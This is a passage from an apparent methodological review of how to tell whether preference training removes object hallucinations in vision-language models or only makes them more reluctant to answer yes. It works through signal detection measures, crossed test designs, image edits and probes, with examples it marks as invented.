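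Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to prior odds. Laubrock told them that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, this difference should shift the log odds of the answer by 2.77. It shifted them by 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. The post-trained models' log odds were generally more extreme, so the prior did not always gain weight relative to the text. The prior was also stated in the prompt, whereas a model's expectation of an oven in a kitchen comes from its training. Still, post-training did not reliably make these models rely less on what they had been told to expect.

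No comparable study has used probes for absent objects to track how a vision-language model changes during preference training. RLAIF-V's preference for real objects could come from a better representation of the image or from a better readout of the same representation, and Lee's measurements can't distinguish between the two.

### Are the remaining errors the plausible ones?

Only Lee's yes/no results separate plausible errors from random ones. RLAIF-V's false alarms fell by about two thirds for both co-occurring and random objects, so its false-alarm rate for co-occurring objects was still about four times its rate for random ones. On yes/no questions, preference training made plausible errors rarer, but they still made up about the same share of the remaining errors.

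None of these studies sorts the false objects in captions by how well they fit the scene. RLAIF-V's CHAIRi of 3.4 percent could mean that training removed likely and unlikely objects alike, or that it removed mostly the unlikely ones and left the likely ones. The trained models drop objects mentioned late in a caption, but this doesn't settle the question, because those objects can be likely or unlikely. The caption results also come from one 2023 base model, one prompt and greedy decoding. Newer models that start with fewer errors may respond differently to the same training.

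## Which measures can tell removal from hiding?

In an invented example, a base model is asked whether various objects are in a scene. It answers yes for 90 percent of the objects that are present and 30 percent of the absent objects that would fit the scene. Two teams train it further, and both new models answer yes for 15 percent of those absent objects. Model A still answers yes for 90 percent of the present objects, while model B does so for 77 percent.

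| Model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 30% | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| A | 90% | 15% | 87.5% | 2.32 | −0.12 |
| B | 77% | 15% | 81% | 1.78 | 0.15 |

Only model A separates present from absent objects better than the base model does. Model B just answers yes less often. Its accuracy rose by a point because accuracy on a balanced test is highest when the criterion is zero, and model B's criterion is closer to zero than the base model's.

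Small tests can miss a real gain in d′. With 100 present and 100 absent objects, the gap in d′ between model A and the base model has a standard error of about 0.3, so a real gain of 0.5 could be mistaken for chance variation. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 0.14.

### Crossing presence with fit

A drop in false reports of ovens could also mean that a kitchen setting has less influence on the model's answers. Testing this requires four kinds of questions, covering present and absent objects, both in scenes where they fit and in scenes where they don't. Most benchmarks lack present objects that don't fit the scene, such as an oven in a bathroom.

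The next table extends the example. All its figures are invented.

| Model | Fitting: hits, false alarms | Unfitting: hits, false alarms | d′, fitting and unfitting | c, fitting and unfitting | Gap in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90%, 30% | 70%, 10% | 1.8, 1.8 | −0.38, 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Better separation | 90%, 15% | 70%, 3.5% | 2.3, 2.3 | −0.12, 0.64 | 0.77 |
| General reluctance | 77%, 15% | 50%, 3.5% | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.15, 0.91 | 0.76 |
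| Weaker schema effect | 77%, 15% | 70%, 10% | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.15, 0.38 | 0.23 |

The last two models give the same answers about objects that fit the scene, so a test needs objects that don't fit to tell the models apart. The generally reluctant model now misses half of the non-fitting objects that are present, while the other model answers those questions as before. The gap in c between the two kinds of object measures how much more evidence a model requires for one that doesn't fit. This gap narrows when the schema effect weakens but doesn't change when a model becomes more reluctant in general.

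Weakening the schema effect doesn't count as removing it, because d′ stays the same. It could also make the model less accurate on ordinary photographs, where a kitchen is good evidence of an oven. Each kind of object also needs its own false-alarm rate, as Hollingworth and Henderson showed for the 1982 scene experiment.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a crossed design to test when language models judge an action worthwhile. It pairs both a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with each of two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. All four resulting questions require the same knowledge, and each tool is right for only one of the rooms.

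They also separated reluctance from a preference for the word "no". Some questions asked whether using the tool was wise. Others asked whether it was a mistake, so answering "no" meant going ahead. If t is the evidence a model requires and b is its preference for "no", the ordinary question gives a criterion of t + b and the reversed one gives t − b. Averaging the two leaves t. In four of 16 models, the preference for "no" explained most of the apparent reluctance. For images, the reversed question could be "Is this kitchen without an oven?"

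Training can also change the criterion with little effect on sensitivity. Dong and colleagues first shifted a model's answers by adding a fixed direction to its activations, then trained the original model to imitate the shifted one. In four models, this changed the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

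### When higher accuracy misleads

In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions about position, colour, number and parts. Hard negatives are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail, such as "left" instead of "right". The original training method mistakenly scored placeholders for the image, which made up 97 percent of the tokens it scored. A corrected version scored only the answer.

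Chodavarapu then tested the models on 444 POPE questions for each kind of lure. The table gives averages over three training runs. Hits and false alarms are calculated from the published scores, on the assumption that the questions with random lures used the same present objects as those with co-occurring lures.

| Training | Lures | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
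| None | Co-occurring | 82% | 43% | 75% | 11% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Original method | Co-occurring | 61% | 86% | 97% | 75% | 1.2 | −1.3 |
| Corrected method | Co-occurring | 77% | 62% | 89% | 35% | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| None | Random | 87% | 38% | 75% | 1% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Corrected method | Random | 89% | 49% | 89% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.0 |

With the original method, the yes-rate doubled from 0.43 to 0.86 and accuracy fell sharply. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model now answered yes to three in four questions about absent objects.

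The corrected method is the more misleading case. Accuracy with random lures rose by 2.6 points, even though false alarms rose from about 1 to 10 percent. The untrained model had missed a quarter of the present objects, so answering yes more often corrected more misses than it added false alarms. The d′ of 2.9 is a rough estimate because it is based on about three false alarms, but nothing in these figures suggests better discrimination.

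All the training questions were about objects that were in the picture, which may be why the model learned to answer yes. If so, this is the reverse of what happened with the speech recogniser in Zolkepli's study, which was trained on recordings without speech and then missed real speech.

### How far to trust d′

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for present and absent objects. If it doesn't, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. Suppose the standard deviation of the evidence is 25 percent larger for present objects than for absent ones. Raising the base model's criterion until false alarms fall from 30 to 15 percent lowers hits from 90 to 81 percent, and d′ rises from 1.81 to 1.91. If the standard deviation is 20 percent smaller instead, hits fall to 74 percent and d′ drops to 1.68.

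A change in d′ of about 0.1 is weak evidence that sensitivity has changed. Laubrock made text-only models more or less inclined towards one answer, which should move only the criterion. In the 14 comparisons without extreme answer rates, the criterion moved reliably every time, but d′ also moved reliably in three. The average change in d′ was 0.10.

When error rates are very low, d′ also depends on how many questions a model answers. Rayeed and colleagues used the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions. A model with no false alarms in 100 questions then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, while one with none in 1,000 gets 0.05 percent. This difference alone raises d′ by 0.7, so models being compared should answer the same number of questions.

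They should also answer the same questions, because a new set of images can change the criterion without any training. When the models in that study judged whether two photographs showed the same animal, 17 of the 18 were biased towards answering yes, and their bias grew as the pairs got harder.

Researchers can avoid assuming equal variation by recording the log odds of "yes" and calculating the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen present object gets higher log odds than a randomly chosen absent one. Adding a constant to the log odds of every answer doesn't change the AUROC. If the usual assumptions hold, the AUROC is 90 percent for the base model, 95 percent for model A and 90 percent for model B.

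### Captions at equal recall

Captioning has no fixed list of questions, so researchers need another way to account for a model that describes less of the image. Lee's test compares the trained model with a base model whose captions are stopped early enough to give the same object recall. The test takes little compute under greedy decoding, because one caption per image is enough to work out where the base model would stop at every setting. With random sampling, each setting needs its own run.

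If the trained model still names fewer false objects at equal recall, saying less in this particular way doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Two models with equal recall can still name different objects. One might mention the refrigerator and miss the cup, while the other does the opposite. Two models could also have the same CHAIR score when one falsely reports ovens in kitchens and the other falsely reports elephants. To tell them apart, researchers would have to sort the false objects by how well they fit the scene.

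Sandhu and colleagues used a random-head control to show that the choice of attention heads mattered, but they accept that this doesn't establish better grounding.

### Editing the object out

Editing an object out of a photograph removes the visual evidence for it but keeps the rest of the scene. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a detector to find objects in COCO photographs and masked each one until the detector no longer found it. Several models then described each edited picture ten times. The researchers kept about 800 pictures in which every model named the missing object in at least half of its descriptions. Typical missing objects were boats by the water, trains on railway lines and sinks in bathrooms.

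They used these pictures to compare preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5. Re-Align and mDPO contrast the original image with an altered or different one during training. HII-DPO, their own method, trains on sentences about edited pictures. The table shows how often each model reported the missing object.

| Training | 7B, yes/no | 7B, captions | 13B, yes/no | 13B, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
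| None | 52.2% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| Re-Align | 49.9% | 49.0% | 39.4% | 51.1% |
| mDPO | 50.7% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| SENTINEL | 38.3% | 38.8% | 56.8% | 36.5% |
| HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% | 43.8% | 17.5% |

The training methods rank differently on captions than on direct questions. For the 7B model, mDPO cut false reports in captions by 15 points but hardly changed the answers to direct questions. Among the 13B models, Re-Align did best on direct questions but worst of the trained models on captions. As with CSR in Lee's study, a model can stop mentioning an object and still say it is there when asked.

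These scores can't separate removal from hiding, because every object asked about is absent and a model that always said no would get a perfect score. The test should also include a question about the same object in the unedited photograph, as POPEv2 does. If the model reports the oven in the original but not in the edited version, it is using the evidence that the edit removed.

The selection of pictures also favours trained models. Yang and colleagues chose pictures that had fooled untrained models, so almost any change to a model might reduce errors on them. Requiring several models to make the same error only partly solves this problem. The mask can also be a clue, so a fair control would put a mask of the same size elsewhere in the original photograph.

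When the researchers added pairs of edited and original images to SENTINEL's training data, the 7B model's false reports fell to 13.5 percent on direct questions and 8.6 percent in captions. Its scores on four general tests also fell slightly. Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes a model more reluctant to describe details. A hit rate would have shown any such reluctance.

### Swapping or removing the image

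Researchers can also keep the text and change the whole image, as Lee did with the trained models. Lee ran a similar check on the base model, using the objects that only that model had named. The model's confidence helped separate real objects from false ones, with an AUROC of 68 to 69 percent. With the wrong image, the AUROC fell to 52 to 54 percent, close to chance.

Swapping a kitchen for a beach removes both the oven and the kitchen, so a model that relies only on the scene would also pass. Swapping the kitchen for another kitchen without an oven is a stricter test.

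Testing a model with a blank image shows how much it can answer from the text alone. Before the corrected training, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 48.5 percent of Chodavarapu's own test questions correctly with the real image and 39.2 percent with a plain grey one. Afterwards, it answered 51.1 percent with the real image and 44.6 percent with the grey one. Accuracy rose, but the image's contribution, measured as the gap between the two scores, fell from 9.3 to 6.5 points. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the gap grew from 14.0 to 17.2 points, so the same training can affect models differently.

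Blank images can produce strange answers, though. On a separate counting test, the untrained models answered "0" to between 32 and 99 percent of questions about a grey image, and "0" was almost never correct, so their low scores don't show that the text was uninformative. Ko and colleagues' contextual preference gain would have the same weakness if it were calculated with and without the image instead of the caption, and a blank image replaced the original.

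### Changing the question

Some questions presuppose the lure, such as "What colour is the oven?" for a kitchen without one. A model that has only become reluctant to say yes may still answer "white". But a model that has learned to reject such questions may do so even when there is an oven. Each question therefore needs a matching picture that contains the object. If the error has been removed, the model should reject the question only when the object is absent. Training on this format can improve the score without improving answers in other formats.

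The measured improvement can depend heavily on the question format. In Chodavarapu's tests of spatial relations, the corrected training raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 62.8 to 85.9 percent on multiple-choice questions, but no version of the training raised accuracy by more than about three points on true/false statements.

Prompt wording alone can change a model's score more than training does. The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 38.3 percent on Chodavarapu's questions with one prompt and 48.5 percent with another. An early comparison used different prompts before and after training, and about 10 points of its 12.3-point gain came from the prompt.

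Making a model choose between two objects that fit the scene equally well prevents a bias towards answering yes from affecting the result. But the model can still favor an option because of its position. On the spatial questions, Idefics2-8B appeared to gain 0.8 points from training when the options were in their original order, but the gain was 6.0 points when averaged over both orders. LLaVA-1.5-7B appeared to gain 6.7 points in the original order, but the averaged gain was 3.2.

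Sampling can reveal errors that greedy decoding hides. Suppose training lowers the probability of "oven" at some point in a caption from 55 to 45 percent, and the next most likely word rises to 55. Greedy decoding then never produces "oven" at that point, although the model has barely changed. If the model samples ten captions that reach the same point, the chance that at least one names an oven is 99.7 percent. Sampling also adds random errors, so researchers should compare how often objects that fit the scene return with how often objects that don't fit return.

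### Information that a model doesn't use

A linear probe can show that a model's activations contain information about an object, but the model's answer may still not depend on it. Suppose the score for "yes" is

score = 0.2 × p + 1.0 × k

where p is 1 if an oven is present and −1 if it isn't, and k is 1 in a kitchen and −1 elsewhere. The model says yes when the score is above zero. In a kitchen the score is 1.2 with an oven and 0.8 without one, so the answer is always yes. A probe that reads p would be right every time.

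The probe can also mislead. Ovens in ordinary photographs are usually in kitchens, so a probe for "oven" may detect the kitchen instead. Training and testing the probe on the crossed design would prevent this. Researchers can then change the activations that the probe reads and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the probe has found information that the model isn't using for that answer.

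Training can remove errors just by giving more weight to p, so probes are more useful for explaining why the answers improved than for establishing that they did.

### Detectors that mostly measure position

Other methods try to identify false objects from the model's internal activity while it writes. In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) propose the Prelim Attention Score, which adds up the attention from an object word to the words already in the caption. A high score suggests that the model is relying on its own text. On COCO images, the score separated LLaVA-1.5-7B's false objects from its real ones with an AUROC of 84.2 percent.

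The sum includes more words as the caption gets longer, and false objects tend to come late, so position alone could explain part of the score's success. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tested a form of image swap that compares an object's score under the real image with its average score under many others. The swap did worse for LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 76.6 percent, but better for MiniGPT-4, at 88.1 percent compared with 85.6.

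In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) show that accounting for position can reverse a result, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Across 5,000 COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B paid more attention to the image on average when it named real objects than when it named false ones. But when positions were compared one at a time, false objects got as much attention or more at most of them.

| Place in caption | Attention for real objects | Attention for false objects |
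|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 (80% of mentions) | 0.32 (20% of mentions) |
| Late | 0.10 (20% of mentions) | 0.12 (80% of mentions) |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.16 |

False objects get more attention in both rows but less on average, because most of them come late, when attention to the image is low.

Repetition is another confounder. Models attend to the image more when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often than false ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions, the difference in attention between real and false objects mostly disappeared. Plain accuracy doesn't help either, because a detector that called every object real would be right over 84 percent of the time.

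HaloProbe separates these influences. One classifier learns from internal activity, using data in which real and false objects are equally common at each position and level of repetition. It gives a probability f that the object is real. Another uses only position and repetition, and gives a probability g. Bayes' rule combines them:

probability that the object is real = f × g ÷ [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

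If f is 0.3 and g is 0.9, the result is 0.79. After preference training, g could rise just because the model names fewer objects late in its captions. If f separated real objects from false ones better, that would be more relevant to removal, but it would still only show that the information is available.

### Errors in the answer key

Because CHAIR counts unlabelled objects as false, its scores depend on how complete the labels are. Long and colleagues scored the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions with two sets of labels. The false share was 15.1 percent with COCO's labels and 11.8 percent with their own fuller set. Missing labels probably explain some of the difference, but the fuller set also covers twice as many kinds of object.

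Missing labels can make hiding look like removal. Suppose a model's captions name 300 objects, of which 30 are false and 20 are real but unlabelled. Because the unlabelled objects are counted as false, the measured false share is 16.7 percent, while the true share is 10 percent. If training makes the model drop 15 of the unlabelled objects and nothing else, the measured share falls to 12.3 percent while the true share rises to 10.5 percent. Comparing captions at equal recall wouldn't reveal this, because recall counts only labelled objects.

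Training on incomplete labels can have a similar effect. When Long and colleagues rewarded the model according to COCO's labels, coverage rose from 64.3 to 78.8 percent measured against those labels, but only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent measured against the fuller ones. The false share fell by 1.2 points on COCO's labels and by 0.2 points on the fuller ones. The model seems to have learned mainly to name the kinds of object that earned a reward.

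In yes/no tests, missing labels can also exaggerate the effect of a schema. An unlabeled oven is more likely in a kitchen than on a beach, so label errors should be concentrated among lures that fit the scene. If 5 percent of those lures are really present, a model with a 90 percent hit rate and a true false-alarm rate of 5 percent will appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 9 percent. People should therefore check that the lures are absent before comparing fitting with unfitting ones.

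The table shows what each test should find if training has done only one of the two. Real training can do both.

| Test | Removal | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about fitting objects | d′ rises | c rises and d′ stays the same |
| Crossed presence and fit | False alarms fall and hits hold up in both kinds of scene | Hits and false alarms fall in both kinds of scene |
| Forced choice between equally fitting objects | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays the same |
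| Captions at equal recall | Fewer false objects than the base model stopped early | About as many false objects |
| Object edited out | The model reports it in the original but less often in the edited picture | The model reports it less often in both |
| Image swapped | Preference for real objects grows, but only with the right image | No added preference that depends on the image |
| Question that presupposes the lure | The model rejects false premises and accepts true ones | The model accepts both or rejects both |
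| New prompts and repeated sampling | Fitting errors stay rare at the same hit rate | Fitting errors return as the model says more |
| Linear probe | Same or better separation | Same separation |
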